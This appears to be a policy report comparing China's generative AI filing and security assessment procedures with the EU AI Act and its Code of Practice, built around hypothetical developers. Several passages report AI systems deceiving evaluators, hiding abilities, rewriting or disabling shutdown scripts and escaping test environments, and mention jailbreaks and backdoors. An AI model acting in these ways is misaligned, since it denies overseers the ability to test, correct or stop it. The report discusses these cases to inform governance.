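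In January 2023 the authorities extended algorithm filing to "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, voices, music, images or virtual people. The rules apply to both the company that offers the service and the company that supplies the technology. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of a public app and website, and once as the technical supporter of products for business customers.

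The Generative AI Measures added the third layer in August 2023. Article 17 requires certain providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. As written, this only applies the existing procedure to a new technology.

### Which services have to file

Article 17 covers services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, but the Measures don't define the phrase. The definition comes from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services. Creemers's *Translation* (2018) of those rules gives two groups:

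- forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, public accounts and similar services;
- any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions, or that could incite people to engage in specific activities.

A chatbot can write a thousand versions of a petition or a call to boycott a shop, so it fits easily into the second group. Bit Wise finds that the full procedure for generative AI generally applies to every product open to the public, including image generators and models accessed through an API. Industry insiders thought it might also cover some products meant only for businesses. The filing of the water ministry's model also suggests that a service can be covered even if it has little obvious power to mobilise people.

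Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. Hosting a service abroad doesn't exempt it from the Measures. If a foreign service available in mainland China breaks the rules, Article 20 allows the CAC to have other agencies block it.

The final text is milder than the draft that the CAC published in April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) rendered in *Translation*.

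| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public services that need a security assessment | All | Those with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
| Accuracy of what the model generates | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
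| Unlawful output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers must stop and correct it promptly, and report it to the authorities |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Must sign a service agreement if they register |
| Fine in the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but other laws may impose one |

Some of the draft's requirements were impossible to meet, because nobody knew how to build a language model that only tells the truth, and this is still the case. The final version instead requires providers to make an effort. It is stricter in one respect, because providers must now report unlawful content to the authorities when they find it.

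The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as applying to research, development and use as well as to public services, which would have put every laboratory under the rules. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft covered only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. On that reading, the final Measures only make explicit an exemption that the draft implied.

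The concession on security assessments was also modest. The draft required an assessment from anyone offering a service to the public, while the final text requires one only from services with the two attributes (Library of Congress, 2023). But if officials think nearly every public chatbot has those attributes, most companies still need an assessment.

Another small but more important edit removed the 2018 rules, which the draft had named as the basis for the assessment. The final text refers only to "relevant state provisions", which left the CAC room to develop a new assessment for generative AI, and it did so.

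### Filing, filing again and registering

A company may now encounter three procedures, and English-language sources use the same few words for all of them.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm, including those behind feeds and search results | The CAC's online filing system | Forms and a self-assessment; largely a formality |
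| Full filing | A generative AI service for the public | A provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | A longer set of documents, and tests by officials |
| Registration | An application or function that directly calls a model already filed | A local CAC office | A simpler local procedure |

The full filing is in addition to the algorithm filing. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that companies usually complete the algorithm filing first, and that those with a public generative AI service then go through the full filing. The authorities publish algorithm filings on a dedicated website. Provincial offices announce the full filings, and the national CAC collects them in periodic notices.

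Registration is for companies that build on someone else's model. For example, a travel agency that connects its booking app to a filed model only has to register the app locally. If the agency retrained the model on its own data, it would probably no longer be calling the filed model "directly" and might need a full filing.

The two procedures are easy to confuse in English. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) uses "registration" both for the city's roughly 200 fully filed models and for its 147 registered applications. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) counts only registrations, so Shanghai's 211 is not comparable with Beijing's 200.

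The national totals below come from official figures. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives those for February. The April totals are the February totals plus Digital Policy Alert's figures for March and April. The next two rows come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the last row comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

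| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China added 497 full filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, with 520 added compared with 330. These totals are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed. They are also a poor guide to frontier models, because most of these services are surely well behind the frontier and one company can file several.

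### From the provincial office to the public list

Beiyan, a hypothetical Shanghai company, has trained a model about as capable as Larkfield's Heron and wants to offer its model as a free chatbot.

Beiyan first files its algorithm, then completes the full filing for its chatbot with the Shanghai office of the CAC. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start the full filing themselves or wait for officials to ask, so Beiyan would be wise to contact the office well before it announces a launch date.

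The office wants a set of documents. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces a technical standard under which companies assess their own service and submit the report when they file. According to Bit Wise, Beiyan would also attach:

- its service agreement with users;
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data;
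- a list of the keywords it blocks;
- the questions it uses to test the model.

An official could not learn from anything on this list how many planted software flaws the model can exploit, although the test questions could include some about hacking.

Beiyan must also create test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before the public does. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations, but they didn't know which ones. There is no official description of what the testers try, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the tests focus on content.

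Suppose the testers get the chatbot to produce something politically unacceptable. Beiyan doesn't receive a formal refusal. It fine-tunes the model, perhaps adds keywords to its blocking list, and invites the testers to try again. This can go on for several rounds. The testers don't have to ask the same questions each time, so Beiyan can fix every fault they found and still face another round.

The file then goes to the national CAC. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices test models themselves, while others said they only forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. It also changed quickly in 2024, so one company's experience was a poor guide to what another would face three months later.

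Once the national CAC accepts the filing, Beiyan's chatbot goes on the public list. In Apple's entry, for example, the filing company is Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) and the filing number begins with "Shanghai", according to Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026). *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026) reports that Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026 and that the CAC announced it a week later, together with services from six other phone makers, including Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung. The entry lists the service and the company behind it, but no test results or description of what the service can do.

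Beiyan must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. Users, rivals and officials can check the number against the list, which makes unfiled chatbots easier to spot.

A filing covers a particular service, so a company may need to change it when the service expands. In November, Apple completed a further filing step to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The EU's rules, by contrast, would not require Larkfield to notify the Commission again just because Heron became available on a laptop.

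### Whether filing is a licence in all but name

News reports often treat filing as permission. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) and China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) both describe Apple's filing that way. Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to permission. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observation that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan, however, found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

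The law's wording supports Zhang's view. Article 23 of the Measures requires providers to obtain administrative permits where *other* laws call for them, which implies that the filing in Article 17 isn't one. China's general rules on internet services likewise distinguish permits from filings. Commercial services need a permit and non-commercial ones only have to file, according to a translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

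The same rules forbid anyone to offer an internet service without a licence or a filing. A filing can therefore be compulsory before launch without being a licence. The distinction depends on whether officials may refuse it because they dislike the service.

The algorithm rules of 2022 give them little scope to do so. Under Article 25, officials have 30 working days to accept a filing if the documents are complete, and they reject it if documents are missing. The 2018 rules on security assessments go further by requiring many providers to submit their report before launch. Officials can then order a new assessment, inspect the company or call in experts. But the rules don't require the service to stay offline until officials have finished. Read literally, the two sets of rules would allow Beiyan to send in its assessment, launch the chatbot the next day and file the algorithm a week later.

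In practice, Beiyan would be unwise to release its chatbot before officials are satisfied with the content controls. Bit Wise concludes that officials get access to generative AI products before release and can keep them offline until then. If the officials do nothing, the chatbot stays unreleased. In this respect, the full filing is much closer to asking for permission than anything in the EU's AI Act.

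Early launches also suggest that companies could not release chatbots whenever they liked. Baidu presented its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Several competitors opened theirs on the same day, which is unlikely to have been a coincidence.

It is harder to find out how often officials hold a service back, because the CAC publishes successful filings but not pending or abandoned ones. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45%, or roughly 137, had completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. Even if none of those 60 had completed the filing, about 108 of the unfiled models came from other developers. Some were probably still in testing, and others may have been for internal use,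 so the figure doesn't show that officials blocked anyone.

Apple is the best-known recent case of a long wait. It launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, more than 20 months before it completed the filing in China. It is unclear how much of the delay officials caused, because Apple's application date is not public and Apple also had to find Chinese partners, which Tate identifies as Baidu and Alibaba.

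Under the Measures, the authorities can warn a company that doesn't file, order it to make corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend its service. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That total covers various kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many services were unfiled, but it does make the threat of suspension credible.

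One reason not to call the whole system a licence is that companies building on a filed model can register instead, which is easier. Registrations now outnumber new full filings. Between September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the national CAC accepted 133 full filings. Zhang's description of companies registering with a local office fits this route quite well.

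The testing may also have become lighter since Bit Wise's interviews. Accepting 133 filings in two months means more than three per working day. Provincial offices and outside testers can share that work, but they can hardly spend weeks on each service. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering limiting thorough checks to higher-risk services. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the procedure and reduce its cost to companies.

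For a public chatbot based on a new model, though, the filing seems to work as a licence without some of the usual protections. A company that is refused a licence can challenge the decision, whereas Beiyan would only receive another request to improve its model. That suits the officials, who don't have to justify a refusal, and it may also suit a large company that would rather retrain a model than argue with its regulator in public. It is harder on a small company that can't afford to keep a finished product offline.

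The procedure also gives companies a reason to avoid it. Bit Wise suggests that some may sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait for a result in China. Beiyan could offer its chatbot in Singapore months before anyone in Shanghai could use it, while Chinese officials might still be asking for changes to the model.

### New duties in 2026

Separate interim measures on human-like interactive AI services came into force in July 2026. They cover services such as companion chatbots, which imitate a person and may encourage users to form an emotional attachment. The CAC's filing figures for September and October include one service of this type. That is very few for such a popular product, but the CAC may have counted older companion apps as ordinary chatbots.

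The authorities now also keep a separate count of AI services that run on phones. They announced the first seven in July and three more in September and October. A phone maker that works with a company that has already filed a model can't necessarily use the simpler registration. Apple had Chinese partners but still went through the full filing, perhaps because its service does more than pass requests to someone else's model.

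A larger change may come from a general AI law. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, called in July for faster work on one, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could turn the filing into a formal licence. The CAC and the ministries that issued the 2023 Measures couldn't easily do this themselves, because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules. The licence would probably come with published criteria and deadlines, so Beiyan would know how long it had to wait.

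## What China's security assessment tests

Before officials try out Beiyan's chatbot, the company has to assess it and put the results in its file. The assessment instructions deal almost entirely with the training data and what the chatbot says.

The original instructions are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on them, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have to pass the tests themselves.

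The "T" marks the standard as recommended, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists it that way too. Beiyan could in principle use other methods, but ignoring the standard would be risky because its introduction says that it supports filing, and officials can keep the chatbot offline until they are satisfied.

Unlike the national standard, TC260-003 also has rules about the report. Beiyan can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It must mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and explain any failures. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment and for its legality. The national standard doesn't expressly repeal TC260-003, so officials may still expect these signatures.

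### The 31 risks

Both documents use practically the same list of risks.

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content banned by law |
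| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; using someone's likeness without permission; damaging a reputation; damaging someone's honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
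| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is too unreliable to help the user |

Some of these are very broad, and four of the five groups end with a catch-all, so Beiyan can't know in advance everything an official might object to.

### The checks on training data

Beiyan has to check each source of training data, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of a random sample contains any of the first 29 risks, Beiyan can't use the source. It checks again after collecting the data, and then filters all of it.

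The assessors test the remaining data. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass. If Beiyan has 10 billion documents, the software must check a billion of them, and up to 20 million of those can fail. Despite its higher pass mark, the software check may show little more than that the filter ran, because Beiyan may use the same keywords and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) to filter the data and to test it. People should notice things that the software misses.

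The assessors also sample Beiyan's records. They check the licences of at least a tenth of its open-source datasets and the contracts for a tenth of its data purchases. For data that Beiyan collected itself, they look for records of the source of at least 1,000 items and check 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden its collection. Beiyan can use foreign data if it combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither document gives a ratio.

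The national standard's test for personal information is much stricter. The assessors draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and any that contain personal information need the consent of the people concerned. Suppose one document in a thousand contains someone's details without consent. The chance that 4,000 random documents include none of these is

0.999^4000 ≈ 0.02,

so Beiyan would almost certainly fail. The method also allows for other circumstances recognised by law, which might rescue some of the documents. In a note on its translation of the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, the US research centre CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in Chinese AI. The doubt seems justified here, since a company that trains on billions of web pages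 can hardly ask everyone they mention.

### The question banks

Beiyan writes at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover all 31 risks and every language and type of content that the service offers. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums come to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130,

which leaves Beiyan free to distribute the other 870 as it likes. It must update the questions at least once a month.

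Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the chatbot refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks. The other contains questions it should answer, so Beiyan cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. This bank has at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, as well as gender and health.

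The table gives the minimum samples and the pass marks in the national standard.

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
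| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

TC260-003 has the same pass marks, but it requires separate rounds of 1,000 questions for keywords and for classifiers. The only figures in the main text of the national standard are the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, so Beiyan can more easily argue for an alternative.

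The 90% applies to the model's answers before any filter changes them. Beiyan can't improve its score by filtering out bad answers, but it can by training the model to refuse.

### What a score of 900 out of 1,000 means

Suppose the assessors draw 1,000 questions at random and accept 900 of the answers. Beiyan has just passed, but a different draw would have given a slightly different score. The usual approximation for the 95% range is

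0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 ± 0.019,

so the model's true rate on questions like these is probably between 88% and 92%. It could be slightly below the pass mark. A model with a true rate of 89% would score at least 900 about 17% of the time, and the standard doesn't limit how often a company can try again. In five independent attempts, the model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

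But sampling error is a smaller problem than Beiyan's control over the test, since Beiyan writes both the questions and the rules for judging the answers. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't require Beiyan to set aside fresh questions for the final test. The model may therefore do well on familiar questions but badly on new ones.

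A model can also get a high overall score despite a serious weakness. Suppose Beiyan's 2,000 questions include the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, and the model gets all 50 wrong. This lowers its score by only 2.5 percentage points. If a bank of 500 questions the model should refuse includes 20 on terrorism, and it answers all 20, it can still refuse 96% of the bank. A chatbot that writes terrorist propaganda on request could therefore pass every test in the table, as long as it did well on everything else. Officials would probably notice this when they tried the chatbot themselves, so their own tests matter more than Beiyan's score.

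A chatbot that scores 90% should give unacceptable answers less than a tenth of the time in everyday use, because most users ask about things like recipes or homework and very few ask about overthrowing the government. If one everyday question in 100 were as provocative as those in the bank, about one answer in 1,000 would be unacceptable. A chatbot that gave 10 million answers a day would then give 10,000 unacceptable ones before filtering. If only one question in 10,000 were that provocative, it would give 100. Officials can't tell from the score which estimate is closer. The bank also doesn't have to include long conversations or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, so a determined user may get much worse answers than the assessors did.

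### Whether officials learn about dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Beiyan could include related questions under other headings, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe under endangering people's health. But the chatbot would pass by refusing, whether or not it knew the recipe.

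If Beiyan's model could exploit 19 of the 40 planted flaws, as Heron can, the standard wouldn't require Beiyan to find that out, let alone report it.

TC260-003 did contain a warning about such risks. Companies were to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on AI's possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The wording was compulsory, but the document set no test or pass mark for these risks. The warning also appeared in Chapter 4, and the assessment had to cover only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could submit a complete report without mentioning any of them.

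The national standard dropped the warning. It added rules for models that run on users' devices and a requirement to check models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The backdoor check is meant to find tampering, so it wouldn't reveal how well an untampered model can hack.

The EU's list looks very different. In the table, the EU column refers to the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

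| Risk | China's security assessment | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Not listed | Always assessed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Not listed, though some questions may fit under terrorism or health | Always assessed |
| Loss of human control | Not listed | Always assessed |
| Large-scale manipulation | Partly covered by false and harmful information | Always assessed |
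| Subversion, separatism and harm to the national image | Tested | Not listed |
| Violence, obscenity and pornography | Tested | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Tested, in nine categories | Assessed if it could be a systemic risk |
| Intellectual property and unfair competition | Tested, in five categories | Not listed; a separate chapter covers copyright |
| Harm to a person's health, reputation or privacy | Tested, in seven categories | Assessed if it could be a systemic risk |
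| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | Tested, in two categories | Assessed if they could be a systemic risk |

The two systems overlap most clearly on manipulation, but they assess it differently. A single false and harmful answer counts against Beiyan, while Larkfield has to consider whether Heron could distort the beliefs of large populations. The Chinese test has the advantage of fixed pass marks, while Larkfield chooses its own hacking test and decides what result would be too dangerous. But two Chinese companies that both score 92% may have written questions of very different difficulty, which makes their scores harder to compare.

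### Chinese guidance on frontier risks

The Chinese authorities take dangerous capabilities seriously. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned in September that US models such as Anthropic's Mythos pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. It also says that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a British government testing environment in August. None of the question banks would have shown whether Kimi K3 could do that.

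Most official Chinese thinking on these risks is in a guidance document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, published in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, the revision also covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European standards office in China.

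TC260 released a third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The risks it covers are much closer to those in the EU Code. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that gain unauthorised access to systems, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that broke out of tests and into real systems. It also warns that AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) might start cyberattacks without being asked.

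If a dangerous model can hide its abilities from evaluators, it could get a low hacking score from Beiyan's testers. The EU Code requires companies to minimise this risk in their tests, but the Chinese filing standard does not require a hacking test or any precautions against a model deliberately failing one.

Officials could still use the governance framework informally. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, who says regulators can use it as a yardstick even though it isn't mandatory. An official could ask Beiyan whether its model had ever resisted being shut down, but Beiyan wouldn't know beforehand whether officials would ask or what answer would be good enough.

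Companies and research institutes have gone further in setting out what to test. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on four risks that nearly match the EU's four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red lines in a framework by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

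For each of the four risks, DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek can publish their weights once they pass its safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but are still behind the frontier. They need further analysis and safeguards, and DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee must approve the release of their weights.
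- L3 models are at the frontier or beyond it. They also need the committee's approval, and DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well short of its red lines and keep written records.

According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek will turn off its online service's filters when it tests any model that it plans to release openly, because those filters don't come with the weights. This could change the results considerably. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

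The tiers in DeepSeek's policy depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor published the weights of a much stronger model, a DeepSeek model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. The records for L3 models are internal, and published accounts of the policy mention no duty to send those records to the CAC. Liu questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy is evidence that a Chinese developer considers frontier testing feasible, but it doesn't give officials a right to the results.

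### Whether frontier tests could become part of filing

As of early December 2026, no published Chinese rule or draft appears to require tests for cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of control as part of filing. Several projects could lead to such a requirement.

In May, the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents. They require developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. A mandatory national standard on agents is also in preparation. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* describes planned requirements for human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. These would help people stop a misbehaving agent, but a developer could install an emergency switch without testing whether the model would try to disable it. Some of those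 involved also object that the technology is immature and that nobody has clearly defined an agent.

TC260 has also set up a working group on AI security. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write the framework that DeepSeek used, so at least one of the group's leaders knows how to design frontier tests. The group had eight proposals for new standards at its first meeting in spring 2026.

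A draft standard from July would classify and grade the security risks of AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). Officials could use the grades to decide which services need more testing. But the grades would apply to applications, and a simple-looking chatbot may run on a very capable model. The government's planned safety benchmark focuses on models, but the risks it is known to cover are different from those posed by frontier capabilities.

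The broadest plan emerged in November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, describes future standards that would cover AI from development to deployment and address the possibility of it escaping human control. The reports give no timetable.

If the CAC added frontier tests to the filing, it would have more leverage than the EU's AI Office, because Beiyan's chatbot would stay offline while officials studied the hacking results. The CAC already handles many filings, so it would need to limit the tests to the most capable models. It would also need testers who could recognise that a score of 6 out of 40 was too low, which is a very different skill from judging whether an answer is politically acceptable.

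## When a model counts as deployed

If the CAC added hacking tests to its filing procedure, Beiyan's model would undergo them shortly before its public launch. By then, Beiyan's engineers might have used the model for months, and business customers might have bought access to it. "Before deployment" can mean before internal use, before sale to businesses, or before public launch, so a report submitted just before the public launch may come long after the model was first used.

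Suppose Larkfield finishes training Heron on 11 June, and its own engineers start writing software with it on 15 June. Ten selected organisations get access on 20 July, and Heron goes on sale to everyone on 17 August. When Larkfield places Heron on the EU market depends on who the ten organisations are. The date is 17 August if all of them are American companies working in the United States, but probably 20 July if one is a hospital in Lyon.

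Supplying Heron to the hospital would bring the deadline for its Model Report forward by four weeks. The Code also requires a full risk assessment before a model is placed on the market, and Larkfield had planned to work on that until 14 August. Larkfield would have to hurry the assessment or make the hospital wait.

The best time for a report depends on the danger. Theft of the weights, or an attack like M4's on MiniMax, can happen long before a model has any customers. The Chinese filing comes just before public launch. That timing makes sense for a procedure for checking what a chatbot tells the public, but it would be late for a test of whether the model can break into networks.

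### What the EU rules cover before market placement

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. This definition sets no minimum number of customers and doesn't require a public launch.

Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Larkfield could probably rely on this if it used Heron only to tidy its accounts, but not if it used Heron to reject job applicants. Software development is harder to classify. If Heron writes most of the code in a product that Larkfield sells, Heron looks essential to that product, even though no customer uses it directly.

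The recital adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the internal-use exemption never covers these models, or only that the obligations always apply once they are on the market. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, so the question remains open.

The Act's separate exemption for research and development before market placement doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

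The Code applies earlier because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They choose when to run the lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also protect the weights from theft until they publish or delete them, unless a more capable model is already available for download.

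If a test in May put Heron past Larkfield's hacking tier, the Code would therefore require Larkfield to make the risk acceptable before it continued training. But Larkfield wouldn't have to send the result to the AI Office until it submitted the Model Report, which could be months later.

The table applies both systems to five cases. It assumes that the model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier.

| Case | EU rules | China's 2023 Generative AI Measures |
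|---|---|---|
| Used only inside its developer | Probably not on the market if the use is purely internal, but the developer must still notify the Commission if it plans an EU release | No filing |
| Given to selected organisations | On the market once one of them gets it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free | Probably no filing, unless they offer it to the public |
| Sold through an interface | On the market once customers in the EU can use it | Full filing if the public can sign up; usually none if only businesses can |
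| Released as downloadable weights | On the market once the developer posts them as part of a commercial activity | Probably no filing for the download alone, but a company that runs a public chatbot on the weights must file |
| Chinese model offered only to businesses or abroad | On the market only if the offer includes customers in the EU | Usually no filing |

A model could fall outside both systems. If Beiyan sold its model only to Chinese banks, it would probably not have to file with the CAC or report to the AI Office, even if the model could hack as well as Heron.

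It is hard to decide when releasing downloadable weights counts as commercial. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who post their models alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. A university could reasonably reply that it isn't selling anything, but a company would find that harder to argue because free weights often advertise its paid services.

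### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. The model had apparently found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anthropic shared the model with a small group of mainly American companies through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before others had similar tools.

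Farrell (2026) points out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the British institute published its test results within six days of Mythos's announcement. The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access. The EU had a law on such models, but its officials couldn't test Mythos.

On 4 May the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the hacking abilities and risks of its Mythos model, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Two days later the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to members of the European Parliament that the office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access to the model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of Parliament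 and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

In the same week that Politico reported on its talks with the Commission, OpenAI offered officials access to its own model for finding and exploiting software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* describes a plan to share the model with the AI Office, businesses and governments. The offer was useful to the EU, and it also made OpenAI look more cooperative than its rival Anthropic.

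Some officials thought the dispute was getting too much attention. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix their own flaws. That was a good reason not to panic, but officials could not infer from it how much more an attacker could do with Mythos.

#### Whether the Act applied

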